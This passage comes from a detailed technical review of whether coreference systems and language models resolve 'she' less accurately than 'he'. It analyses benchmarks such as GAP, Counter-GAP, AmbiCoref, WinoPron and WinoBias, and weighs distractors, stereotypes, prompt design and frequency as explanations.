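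On GAP, all four systems did worse on feminine pronouns, by 5.0 to 9.9 points. The rule-based system had the largest gap. It doesn't learn from examples, so a shortage of feminine training examples could explain only the other systems' gaps. The rule-based system may have relied on unbalanced lists of names and nouns. But on OntoNotes it did 5.5 points better on feminine pronouns, presumably with the same rules and lists, so the difference between its two results probably comes from the texts.

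The shortage of feminine examples in OntoNotes is not enough to produce a large gap between masculine and feminine pronouns. The 2015 and 2017 networks both learned from OntoNotes, but the 2015 network's two scores were almost equal, while the 2017 network scored 17 points lower on feminine pronouns in OntoNotes text. The 2017 network fits the data explanation best, but either its design made it more sensitive to the shortage or its gap has another cause.

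Some of the variation is probably chance, because the feminine OntoNotes scores depend on only 104 groups of linked mentions, compared with 403 for the masculine scores. If a system gets either all or none of the pronouns in each group right, and gets about half of the groups right, the difference between its masculine and feminine scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points, or more if a few groups are very large. On that rough estimate, the rule-based system's feminine advantage could easily be chance. The 17-point gap is about three standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

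A test by Zhao and colleagues seems to contradict the 17-point gap. They swapped the gendered words in the OntoNotes development set, replaced names with neutral labels, and ran a version of the 2017 network retrained on text with the same neutral labels. Its overall F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9, which was not a significant drop. A second system, which used hand-chosen features, fell from 61.3 to 60.3. Errors in the swapping could explain part of these losses.

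However, overall F1 is not very sensitive to problems with "she". Fewer than 20% of the gendered pronouns in the development set are feminine, so swapping genders raises the feminine share by at least 60 percentage points. With a 17-point gap, average F1 on gendered pronouns would fall by about 10 points. If these pronouns accounted for a tenth of the overall score, that score would fall by only one point. The swap test is therefore evidence against a very large gap across OntoNotes, but it could miss a moderate one.

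### More names around "she"

The main objection to the GAP results comes from Webster and colleagues' own baselines. One picked a name from the passage at random, and its F1 was 43.6 on masculine pronouns and 39.3 on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.90. Random guessing uses no training data, so imbalanced training text can't explain this difference.

The researchers inferred that feminine pronouns in GAP have more distractors, meaning other names that a system could choose by mistake. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five names but only 17% with six. To check, they reran the baselines with only the two marked names as candidates.

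| Method | All names, "he" | All names, "she" | F/M ratio | Two names, "he" | Two names, "she" | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random name | 43.6 | 39.3 | 0.90 | 47.5 | 50.5 | 1.06 |
| Nearest name | 50.1 | 42.4 | 0.85 | 50.6 | 47.5 | 0.94 |
| Nearest name in the grammar | 63.0 | 56.2 | 0.89 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1.00 |
| Same grammatical role | 67.1 | 63.1 | 0.94 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 1.00 |
| Translation model | 58.6 | 51.2 | 0.87 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 0.95 |

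The third method measures distance through the structure of the sentence rather than in words. The fourth matches a subject pronoun to the nearest name that is also a subject, and does the same for objects. Both reached parity when choosing between only two names.

Webster and colleagues did not test the four coreference systems with only two names, so nobody knows whether those systems would have reached parity too. The closest substitute is the English-to-German translation model. The researchers picked the name that the model's attention linked most strongly to the pronoun. With two candidates, the model still scored 3 points lower on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones. But the random method scored 3 points higher on feminine pronouns, probably by chance, so a gap of this size is weak evidence.

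The coreference systems' ratios on GAP, from 0.82 to 0.92, are close to the random method's 0.90. The 2017 network had a smaller relative gap than random guessing. But this comparison is too generous to the systems, because distractors affect an accurate system less. A perfect system would have a ratio of 1.00 however many names there were. The simple methods also ignored the gender of names, so they could choose a man's name for "she". A system that recognizes men's names should avoid that mistake.

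Comparing methods of similar accuracy is fairer. The grammatical-role method and the 2017 network had almost the same overall F1 (65.2 and 64.7) and similar ratios (0.94 and 0.92), so most of the 2017 network's gender gap on GAP could come from the passages. The 2016 network had a similar overall F1 (64.2) but a lower ratio (0.88), so the passages explain less of its gap.

### Counting and correcting for distractors

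Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, checked the inference about distractors by marking every personal name in the GAP test set. Feminine passages contained 6.30 names on average and masculine ones 5.55. The correct name was also farther from the pronoun in feminine passages, with an average rank of 2.32 compared with 1.86 in masculine ones, where rank 1 is the name nearest the pronoun.

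They then corrected for both differences by weighting some passages more than others. For example, if 100 feminine passages and 50 masculine ones each contained exactly eight names, each masculine passage could count twice. They looked for weights that balanced the number of names and the position of the correct name at the same time, while distorting the scores as little as possible.

They also replaced F1 with accuracy, because F1 penalizes equally wrong answers differently. In the Kathleen passage, linking "her" to Theresa counts as both a missed link and a wrong link, but linking it to Myra counts only as a missed link, because Myra is not one of the two marked names.

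The correction worked as intended on simple methods. It raised the ratio for choosing the nearest name from 0.78 to 1.00. It also lowered the ratio for always choosing the third-nearest name, which had favored feminine pronouns, from 1.35 to about 1.

When Kocijan and colleagues applied the same weights to 16 trained models, most of the ratios barely changed. SpanBERT-large, a BERT variant trained to predict whole phrases, had the highest overall F1, at 87.7, and its ratio went from 0.94 to 0.93. The most accurate models seem to have ignored extra names well enough that the number of names made little difference.

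This weakens the distractor objection, at least for newer models. The extra names clearly make GAP harder for simple methods, but they don't explain why SpanBERT-large was less accurate on feminine pronouns. Other differences between the passages could still explain it. For example, the feminine passages include many film and television characters, and plot summaries may be harder to follow than biographies.

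### The same passages with men and women swapped

One way to remove such differences is to use every passage twice, once with each gender. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) does this by taking passages from fiction that contain exactly two men's names and two women's names, and swapping the men with the women. For example, a passage in which Tom gets angry at Maria and "he told her to mind her own business" has a swapped version in which Maria gets angry at Tom and "she told him to mind his own business."

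The researchers used fiction because a swapped Wikipedia article would often be false. They also made versions that exchanged the two men's names with each other and the two women's names with each other, so each original became a set of four passages. They kept a set only if human annotators identified the same character in all four. That left 1,002 sets, with equal numbers of originals about "he" and "she".

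Xie and colleagues tested four models trained for coreference on OntoNotes. The table compares their results with those of the same types of model on GAP. All figures are accuracy scores rather than F1.

| Model | GAP, F/M ratio | GAP, weighted ratio | Counter-GAP, "he" | Counter-GAP, "she" | Counter-GAP, F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.97 | 0.96 | 63.1% | 59.5% | 0.94 |
| BERT-large | 0.96 | 0.96 | 72.6% | 72.1% | 0.99 |
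| SpanBERT-base | 0.95 | 0.95 | 71.4% | 69.1% | 0.97 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.94 | 0.93 | 77.3% | 75.4% | 0.98 |

All four models did better on masculine pronouns, by 0.5 to 3.6 points, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except BERT-large. This is the best evidence from real text that the accuracy gap is not just a product of harder passages. But the gap is small, averaging about 2 points. For three of the four models the relative gap is also smaller than on GAP, which suggests that some of the GAP difference did come from the passages. (The two tests use different kinds of writing, so the comparison is only approximate.)

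Averages can also understate the models' sensitivity to gender. A model might resolve one passage correctly only when it is about men and another only when it is about women, and these errors cancel out. Xie and colleagues therefore counted how often changing the characters' gender turned a model's right answer wrong or its wrong answer right. They compared this with how often exchanging names of the same gender did so. Changing gender had a significantly larger effect in all four models, including BERT-large.

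A shortage of feminine training examples could explain the remaining gap, but the results don't prove that it does. Swapping genders replaces both "him" and "his" with "her", which may be harder to resolve because it has two uses. In each family, the two models were pretrained on the same text, but the larger one had a smaller gap. This suggests that larger models learn more from the feminine examples they have, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

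### Coreference data or pretraining?

If a shortage is responsible, it could be in OntoNotes or in the much larger pretraining text. Kocijan and colleagues also tested BERT before any fine-tuning, and its accuracy ratio on GAP was 0.86, or 0.85 with the weights. OntoNotes can't have caused that gap. However, BERT's F1 was only 50 before fine-tuning, and a difference of a few points changes a ratio more when the scores are low.

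In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) trained a small classifier on top of BERT using 2,000 GAP passages, half masculine and half feminine. The classifier predicted whether a pronoun referred to the first name, the second name or neither. On average, it gave "neither" a probability of 13.9% for feminine pronouns and 11.5% for masculine pronouns, although "neither" was correct slightly less often for feminine pronouns (9.8%) than for masculine pronouns (10.3%).

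Kurita and colleagues attributed the difference to BERT's pretraining because the classifier's training set was balanced. They also found that the classifier was somewhat more likely to leave a feminine pronoun unlinked when BERT associated the passage's topic with men. But the feminine passages contain more names and place the right one farther from the pronoun, which could make any classifier less confident that the pronoun refers to either marked name, even with balanced training data. The study did not correct for this, so pretraining is a plausible but unproven cause.

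### Jobs instead of names

The gap is larger in real sentences about people with jobs. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) presents BUG, a collection of about 108,000 sentences, drawn from Wikipedia and medical research, in which a pronoun refers to someone identified by a job. Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by about three to one.

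On 1,720 sentences that people had checked, a SpanBERT system scored 10.2 points higher on masculine pronouns than on feminine ones, and 6.0 points higher on sentences that fit job stereotypes than on those that broke them. These gaps overlap because masculine pronouns in real text more often refer to people in male-dominated jobs. But job stereotypes probably don't explain the whole masculine lead. If accuracy depended only on whether a sentence fit the stereotype, with neutral sentences somewhere in between, the lead could not exceed 6 points.

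The lead for masculine pronouns on BUG is about five times the average gap on Counter-GAP, where the candidates have names. One would expect this difference if women appear too rarely in the training text in roles of any kind, because a system would then be less likely to link "she" to an engineer than to Anna. But BUG does not control for other differences between sentences, so its masculine sentences may also be easier.

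### Is it just frequency?

In *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering*, Aralikatte, Lamm and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model on OntoNotes in an unusual question-answering format. They marked one expression in a sentence, and the model had to find its antecedent in the document. The model found the right antecedent 20% more often for "he" and "his" than for "she" and "her".

The researchers thought this was probably because OntoNotes has half as many feminine pronouns as masculine ones, a smaller imbalance than Webster and colleagues reported. More common pronouns generally scored higher in their results, but the model resolved "it" less accurately than "he", even though "it" was more common. "It" may be harder to resolve because it can refer to objects, organizations and events. The exception still shows that the number of training examples doesn't determine accuracy by itself.

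Aralikatte and colleagues also found that the possessives "his", "her" and "its" all scored higher than "he", "she" and "it", perhaps because a possessive usually has a closer connection to its antecedent. A fair comparison of masculine and feminine pronouns therefore needs the same mix of forms for both.

### When linking "he" is the mistake

A system can score better on "he" because it interprets masculine pronouns more accurately, or because it is more likely to link them to someone. English tests rarely separate these explanations, since most of the pronouns have an antecedent in the text. Some other languages make them easier to separate. In Danish, "the firefighter placed his shoes in the closet" uses "sine" for "his" if the shoes belong to the firefighter. The ordinary words for "his" and "her" mean that the shoes belong to someone else, so linking either one to the firefighter is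 always wrong.

González, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias*, wrote template sentences like this in Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese, and tested coreference models in Russian and Chinese. The Chinese model, trained on the Chinese part of OntoNotes, wrongly linked 17% of masculine pronouns and 14.6% of feminine ones to the person with the job. The Russian model linked very few pronouns, probably because its training data had only about 140 documents, but all 75 that it linked wrongly were masculine.

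On this test, the models made more errors on masculine pronouns. A tendency to link "he" more readily would produce these results and would also raise scores on masculine pronouns in tests where linking is usually correct. Webster and colleagues found that the OntoNotes-trained systems had low recall on GAP because they left many pronouns unlinked. If these systems had a higher threshold for linking "she" than "he", part of the accuracy gap could come from that threshold rather than from a poorer ability to interpret feminine pronouns. This remains a hypothesis for the English systems because González and colleagues did not test English, where the same words serve both purposes.

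### Current models

The scores by gender are outdated. The GAP results from Kocijan and colleagues date from 2020 and the Counter-GAP results from 2023, and both cover models that are now several generations old. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still describes GAP as "a more equitable foundation" for testing pronoun resolution. GAP has equal numbers of feminine and masculine passages, but the masculine ones are easier, and an unweighted score does not correct for this.

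Recent work on real text tends to report overall scores. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026) describes a coreference system built on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters. The system averaged 75.64 across datasets in several languages and came third on the development data, behind two specialized systems. A year earlier, the best system built on a large language model had trailed the leading specialized one by nearly 13 points on average. The paper reports results by dataset, not by pronoun, so we can't tell whether accuracy improved as much for "she" as for "he".

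Porada found that prompted language models with up to 70 billion parameters did well on Winograd schemas but were less accurate than specialized systems on some pronouns in real text. The real-text test pooled "he" and "she" with words such as "it", "they" and "this". Porada also warns that models may have seen older test sets during pretraining. This is a particular risk with GAP, because its Wikipedia passages and answers have been public since 2018.

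Newer scores by pronoun exist for prediction. Trinley and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 correctly reused "he" 88.6% of the time and "she" 61.1%, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 91.0% and 90.4%, respectively.

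## Controlled tests of large language models

Researchers can avoid the differences between real passages by writing sentences from a template, so that "he" and "she" appear in similar contexts. In September 2025, Shore and colleagues ran such a test on two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and found an accuracy gap of 17 to 19 points. The average gap on Counter-GAP, with older and much smaller models, was only about 2 points.

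### The AmbiCoref results

The test used AmbiCoref, a set of sentences that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023. Each mentions two people and then refers to one of them with a pronoun. In 962, the wording strongly favors one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." In the other 968, the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him."

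As in GAP, both candidates always have the same gender. They are typically names or family terms such as "the aunt", so base rates and job stereotypes should matter little.

Yuan and colleagues had asked people to choose one of five answers: definitely the first person, probably the first, mostly ambiguous, probably the second, or definitely the second. Shore and colleagues gave the two models the same instructions and ran every sentence three times. On the 962 unambiguous sentences, they got these results:

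| | "He" sentences | "She" sentences | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.86% | 49.14% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.31% | 34.89% | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.90% | 29.34% | 18.6 |

GPT-4o matched people on masculine sentences but scored 14 points below them on feminine ones. Its 17-point gap between masculine and feminine sentences is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 490 feminine and 470 masculine sentences, the gap is more than five standard errors, though this somewhat overstates the certainty because many sentences share a template. The sentences themselves don't seem to explain much of the gap either, since people had a gap of only 3.7 points on the same set.

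### Right answers and confident answers

There are two ways to score these answers. The strict score counts only a "definitely" answer for the right person, while the near score also accepts "probably". Shore and colleagues give the results by gender without naming the method, but the averages show which one they used. Feminine sentences make up 51% of the set, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy should be about

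0.51 × 34.89 + 0.49 × 52.31 = 43.4

Its strict score was 43.38% and its near score 79.52%. The figures for Llama and for people also average to their strict scores.

The strict score mixes accuracy with stated certainty. A model that always picked the right person, but used "definitely" for men and "probably" for women, would score 100% on masculine sentences and 0% on feminine ones.

Differences in certainty could explain GPT-4o's whole gap. In about 36% of its answers, the difference between its two scores, it named the right person but said "probably". If enough of those answers were about women, GPT-4o could have been equally good at identifying men and women.

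Llama rarely answered "probably", so the same explanation accounts for less of its gap. Its near score was 43.07%, only 4.7 points above its strict score. Even if all those extra answers came from feminine sentences, its near score would be about 38.5% on feminine sentences and 47.9% on masculine ones, leaving a gap of at least 9 points.

In the remaining cases, Llama may have answered "mostly ambiguous" rather than choosing the wrong woman. It heavily favored that answer in three of the four types of sentence in AmbiCoref. If it gave that answer more often about women, the gap would come from those answers.

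The instructions could have encouraged this. Their one worked example was "Chloe told Emma that she was sad," followed by the question "Who was sad?" and the five possible answers, one of which was that the sentence was completely ambiguous. The models therefore saw a sentence about two women, with "she", presented as possibly ambiguous, but no such sentence about men.

People who read the same example showed only a small gap, but language models can react much more strongly to a prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on the unambiguous sentences was 87.70% when the prompt didn't mention ambiguity. It fell to 5.23% when another prompt asked whether the context could resolve the ambiguity, because the model called nearly everything ambiguous. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored only 36% to 42% when the prompt raised the possibility of ambiguity. A feminine example that moved GPT-4o's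 answers by 17 points would have a small effect compared with its 82-point drop in accuracy.

### What a plain question shows

The 87.70% score came from a prompt containing only the sentence and a question about it. Llama scored 90.33% with the same prompt. Shore and colleagues don't split these results by gender, so the gender gap with this prompt is unknown, but the overall scores limit how large it can be.

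To have the same 17.4-point gap, GPT-4o would need to score about 97% on masculine sentences and 79% on feminine ones. Llama would need nearly 100% and 81%, so almost every error would have to be on a feminine sentence. That is possible, but about three-quarters of Llama's errors came from one type of sentence, about people giving or sending things to each other. Llama scored 72% on that type and between 95% and 99% on the other three. Difficulty with that type of sentence is a simpler explanation than difficulty with "she", although the two could overlap.

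A better test would use every unambiguous sentence in two versions that differ only in the gender of the people and the pronoun. Researchers would ask the plain question and separately count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to choose. They would then repeat the five-answer prompt, once with Chloe and Emma as the example and once with two men.

If the models answered the plain question wrong more often for feminine sentences, they would have a real accuracy gap. If the gap appeared only with the five answers, it would be a difference in stated certainty, and if it reversed when the gender of the example changed, it would come from the prompt. Nobody appears to have run this test on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, or on their successors.

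### Confidence by pronoun

If models were generally less confident about "she", that would support the certainty explanation. In January 2026, Sabir and colleagues measured confidence by pronoun in six open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. They looked at calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%.

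To measure this, the researchers sorted predictions into groups by confidence. They then compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

Errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.22 on WinoBias sentences that human annotators had labeled as stereotypically male, and from 0.50 to 0.90 on those labeled female. Google's Gemma 2 was the most extreme, with errors of 0.067 and 0.895. Sabir and colleagues concluded that most models were less reliable with feminine pronouns.

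However, this study counts a pronoun as correct when it fits the stereotype, so male skew alone can produce the difference. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 80% in every sentence. It would always be scored right on the male-labeled sentences, with an error of 0.20, and always wrong on the female-labeled ones, with an error of 0.80. These figures resemble the real results, even though the model treats both kinds of sentence the same way.

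Other ways of dividing the data give less consistent results. When the researchers grouped the WinoBias predictions by the pronoun the model chose, four of the six models had a larger error on "he". On GenderLex, a similar dataset whose sentences end with the pronoun, only two of the six had a clearly larger error on the female-labeled sentences.

The study is good evidence of male skew in Gemma 2. It doesn't show whether a model is less certain about whom "she" refers to, because the models chose pronouns. A test of the AmbiCoref explanation would have to measure how confident a model is in choosing the person a pronoun refers to.

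### The same sentences with each pronoun

*WinoPron* offers the comparison that is easiest to interpret, because only the pronoun changes between versions of a sentence. Gautam and colleagues wrote 360 templates and filled each with four sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

The researchers tested SpanBERT, the specialized coreference systems LingMess and CAW-coref, and FLAN-T5, a Google language model trained to follow instructions. The table gives F1 scores for sentences with two people and omits the smallest FLAN-T5, which scored close to chance.

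| System | "He" | "She" | "They" | "Xe" | "He" minus "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| CAW-coref | 79.6 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 38.6 | 3.0 |
| SpanBERT-base | 62.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 0.7 |
| SpanBERT-large | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 | −0.1 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 64.1 | 66.1 | 60.5 | 58.7 | −2.0 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 81.5 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 70.3 | −1.8 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 | −1.8 |
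| FLAN-T5-xxl | 90.2 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 87.3 | 0.3 |

The two specialized systems scored about 3 points higher on "he", or roughly 11 sentences in 360. SpanBERT was also trained on coreference data but had almost no gap. Three sizes of FLAN-T5 scored about 2 points higher on "she", and the largest was nearly even. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but there is no sign of a general masculine advantage, let alone one of 17 points.

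The test's design may hide some gendered behavior. The pronoun refers to the person with the job in half of the templates and to the other person in the rest. A system that links "he" to jobs too readily would be more accurate on the first half and less accurate on the second, so its average could look fair.

Averages can also hide inconsistency. FLAN-T5-xxl had similar scores for all four pronouns but resolved only 43.9% of the templates correctly with all four. SpanBERT-large was less accurate overall but more consistent, resolving 60.0% of the templates correctly with every pronoun.

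### Unlinked pronouns

Dividing recall by precision gives the share of pronouns that a system linked to anyone. By this measure, the specialized systems LingMess and CAW-coref left about 1% of masculine pronouns and 3% of feminine ones unlinked in sentences with two people. Their links were right about 80% of the time for "he" and 78% for "she", so both missing and incorrect links contributed to the gap.

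*WinoPron* also includes sentences that mention only one person, so a system cannot link the pronoun to the wrong person. LingMess and CAW-coref both had 100% precision on these sentences, but LingMess left 16.7% of feminine pronouns and 13.6% of masculine ones unlinked, and CAW-coref left 15.6% and 10.8%.

Like the Chinese and Russian results, this supports the idea that some systems link "he" more readily than "she". But both sizes of SpanBERT did slightly better on "she" in the one-person sentences.

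The same thing happened on a much larger scale with "xe". LingMess linked only 4.4% of these pronouns in the two-person sentences, all correctly. Its F1 of 8.5 therefore reflects a failure to treat "xe" as a pronoun that refers to someone, rather than links to the wrong person.

### Subject, object and possessive forms

*WinoPron* has equal numbers of subject forms ("he", "she"), object forms ("him", "her") and possessives ("his", "her"). Every system did worst on object forms. FLAN-T5-xxl had an F1 of 96.7 on subject forms, 90.7 on possessives and 79.1 on object forms.

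Gautam and colleagues suggest that frequency is part of the reason, since "him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large pretraining collections. But the sentences also differ. A template for an object pronoun might use the phrase "for him to be able to closely monitor progress", which is more awkward than "his qualifications were in psychology". Unlike a comparison of "him" with "her", a comparison of "him" with "his" therefore changes the sentence as well as the pronoun.

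The pronoun's grammatical form also affects which jobs cause problems. The researchers looked for templates that a system could resolve with one pronoun but not another, and listed the jobs involved. For SpanBERT-large, none of the jobs that caused problems with "she" caused problems with "her" as an object. When they compared "she" with possessive "her", 29% of the jobs on either list were on both. Results for "she" therefore can't be assumed to hold for every feminine form. SpanBERT-base linked "them" to managers too readily and "their" not readily enough.

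### Reusing a pronoun from the text

Tests that score predictions against a correct answer have covered more models. In RUFF, the test set from *Robust Pronoun Fidelity*, a model has to reuse the pronoun that an introductory sentence used for a person. Gautam and colleagues found that the models were more accurate with "he" than with "she", and significantly less accurate with singular "they" and "xe" than with "she".

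In 2026, Trinley and colleagues found a similar lead for "he" in smaller recent models, but not in the largest ones. As with Llama 3.1, the gap disappeared at larger sizes in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 90.4% on "he" and 53.3% on "she", while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 96.4% and 97.6%. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored higher on "she" (92.2%) than on "he" (83.2%).

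Either a low base rate or a shortage of examples could explain the results within the Llama and Qwen families, but neither accounts for OLMo 2's lead on "she".

In the RUFF study, adding a single sentence about a second person with a different pronoun lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who tried a sample of 600 items, some with five such sentences, each got 99.8% right.

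When models that predict the next word made errors, they mostly repeated the other person's pronoun. Once the text had more than one distracting sentence, BERT-large more often reverted to the pronoun it would have chosen without an introduction. Because the models favored "he" without an introduction, this second kind of error should lower accuracy more for "she" than for "he".

Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, ran the same kind of test in German and found no difference between masculine "er" and feminine "sie". German supplies more evidence than English because the noun shows the gender again in the sentence with the blank. For example, a female vet is "die Tierärztin" and a male vet is "der Tierarzt".

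The base-rate explanation predicts an equal score when the context gives a strong clue. But "sie" also means "they", which makes it more common than its use for women would suggest, so the German result doesn't isolate the effect of the clue.

Models that reuse stated pronouns well can still favor masculine pronouns when the text gives no clear gender. *ProText* (2026) reports that models rewriting such passages add masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker".

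### Frequency and accuracy across pronouns

If frequency determined accuracy, models would score highest on the most common pronouns. Hossain and colleagues tested this in 2023 on models ranging from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Each item stated a person's pronouns and then left a blank for the model to fill from 11 sets of pronouns.

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with five newer models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows some of these results alongside the interpretation scores from *WinoPron*. The C4 counts are only a general guide to frequency, because the systems were trained on different texts.

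| Pronoun | Count in C4 | Hossain and colleagues, average accuracy | GPT-4o, accuracy without examples | LingMess, F1 | FLAN-T5-xxl, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They" | 769.3M | 34.2% | 98.2% | 67.5 | 88.0 |
| "He" | 552.7M | 75.4% | 96.3% | 79.2 | 90.2 |
| "She" | 348.0M | 76.3% | 95.2% | 76.3 | 89.9 |
| "Xe" | 2.5M | 14.1% | 96.1% | 8.5 | 87.3 |

Neither set of accuracy figures follows the counts. "They" is the most common word but had less than half the accuracy of "he" in the 2023 test. Most of its occurrences are plural, so the count is a poor measure of how often a model has seen it refer to one person.

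"Xe" is about 140 times rarer than "she", and older models and LingMess handled it poorly, but GPT-4o reused it as accurately as "he". Some older models could already reuse "xe" accurately. In the RUFF study, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did so 96% of the time, and BERT-large scored 78% on "xe" but only 60% on "they".

A rare pronoun has some advantages in a reuse test. It has no competing plural meaning and no long association with particular jobs, and Hossain and colleagues listed its forms in the prompt, so a capable model can copy them. Its disadvantage is that language models often process "xe" as two fragments instead of one word. Comparisons across all the pronouns therefore reflect several factors besides frequency.

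"He" and "she" differ less in these respects and are a fairer pair. In C4 "he" is 1.6 times as common, yet the average accuracy of the 2023 models was 0.9 points higher on "she". The newer results are mixed too:

| Model tested by Tang and colleagues | "He", no examples | "She", no examples | "He", with examples | "She", with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
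| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 80.3% | 85.1% |

When the prompt included solved examples, all five models did better on "she" than on "he", by 2.6 to 5.7 points. A few examples raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on "he" from 21.0% to 77.9%, so its very low scores without examples were probably due to trouble with the task's format.

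Some systems clearly do worse on extremely rare pronouns. But a pronoun that is half or two-thirds as common as another has no consistent disadvantage in these tests, so frequency alone seems unlikely to explain the male advantage.

### When the name and the pronoun conflict

Averages can be nearly equal even when the person's name has a large effect. Hossain and colleagues used 100 names that are mostly male in US records, 100 that are mostly female and 300 that are common for both.

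| Name | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 92.1% | 44.2% |
| Mostly female | 34.7% | 91.4% |
| Common for both | 83.3% | 81.9% |

Accuracy on both "he" and "she" fell by more than half when the person's name was typical of the other gender, even though the prompt had stated the person's pronouns. The drop was larger for "he" with a woman's name than for "she" with a man's name, which made overall accuracy slightly higher for "she". When the name matched the pronoun or was common for both genders, accuracy was about one point higher for "he".

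The results make more sense if a woman's name is a stronger signal than a man's. A low base rate for "she" would predict the opposite result, because "he" with a woman's name should be the easier conflict for a model that leaned toward "he" and gave equal weight to both kinds of name. The older LSTM in *Analysing Neural Language Models* showed a similar pattern, with gendered words mattering mainly for "she".

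Using a different task, Tang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in some newer models. They showed each model a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asked for the person's most likely gender, based on the pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer 41.7% of the time for a woman's name with "he" and 91.5% of the time for a man's name with "she". The figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 52.8% and 81.9%. Qwen-Turbo had the reverse pattern, at 75.7% and 63.1%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored above 98% in both cases.

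This task treats "he" as proof that someone is male, which Cao and Daumé III warn against, and the model doesn't have to choose between two people. But the results show that a name can override an explicit pronoun. A test that gave women less typical names than men, or the reverse, could therefore create a gap between "he" and "she" even if a model handled both pronouns equally well.

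## Separating a male advantage from job stereotypes

A system that relies on job stereotypes can seem to have trouble with "she". To separate the two problems, researchers test each pronoun with both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

### Four kinds of sentence

This gives four kinds of sentence. An invented system might have these accuracy scores:

| | Fits the stereotype | Breaks the stereotype | Average |
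|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | 90% (engineer) | 76% (nurse) | 83% |
| "She" | 84% (nurse) | 62% (engineer) | 73% |
| Average | 87% | 69% | 78% |

The accuracy gap is the difference between the rows (83 − 73 = 10 points), and the stereotype gap is the difference between the columns (87 − 69 = 18 points).

Across both pronouns, the system scores 76% on engineers and 80% on nurses, so engineers are slightly harder for it overall. Its stereotype gap is also larger on "she" (22 points) than on "he" (14 points). These two differences are equivalent, because the difference between the stereotype gaps is always twice the difference between the two jobs' average scores. We would expect a larger stereotype gap on "she" if the training text had too few women in job roles, but also if the engineer sentences were simply harder.

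Real text rarely contains equal numbers of the four kinds of sentence. If a test has 300 "he" sentences, of which 240 fit the stereotype, and 100 "she" sentences, of which 40 fit, the same system scores 87.2% on "he" and 70.8% on "she". The gap between "he" and "she" grows from 10 points to 16.4. The stereotype gap also grows, from 18 points to 20.1, because most of the sentences that fit the stereotype use "he". Scoring each kind separately and averaging the four scores equally removes the distortion.

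### Both gaps in Llama models

WinoBias has both pronouns for each type of job, in equal numbers. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, used it to measure how accurately three Llama models from 2023 and 2024 interpreted pronouns:

| Model | Stereotype gap, in points | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.8 | 2.7 |

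The stereotype gap was more than four times the accuracy gap in every model, so on these sentences, whether the pronoun fit the job's stereotype mattered far more than whether it was "he" or "she". Two of the accuracy gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

### Both gaps in real sentences

On BUG, the collection of real sentences about people with jobs, the order was reversed, and SpanBERT's masculine lead (10.2 points) was larger than its stereotype gap (6.0 points).

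Levy and colleagues built the BUG dataset by searching Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 papers for 14 grammatical patterns that usually link a pronoun to a job. For example, one pattern finds sentences about an officer who distinguished "himself" or "herself". They then used US census figures to label each sentence as fitting the job's gender stereotype, contradicting it or neutral.

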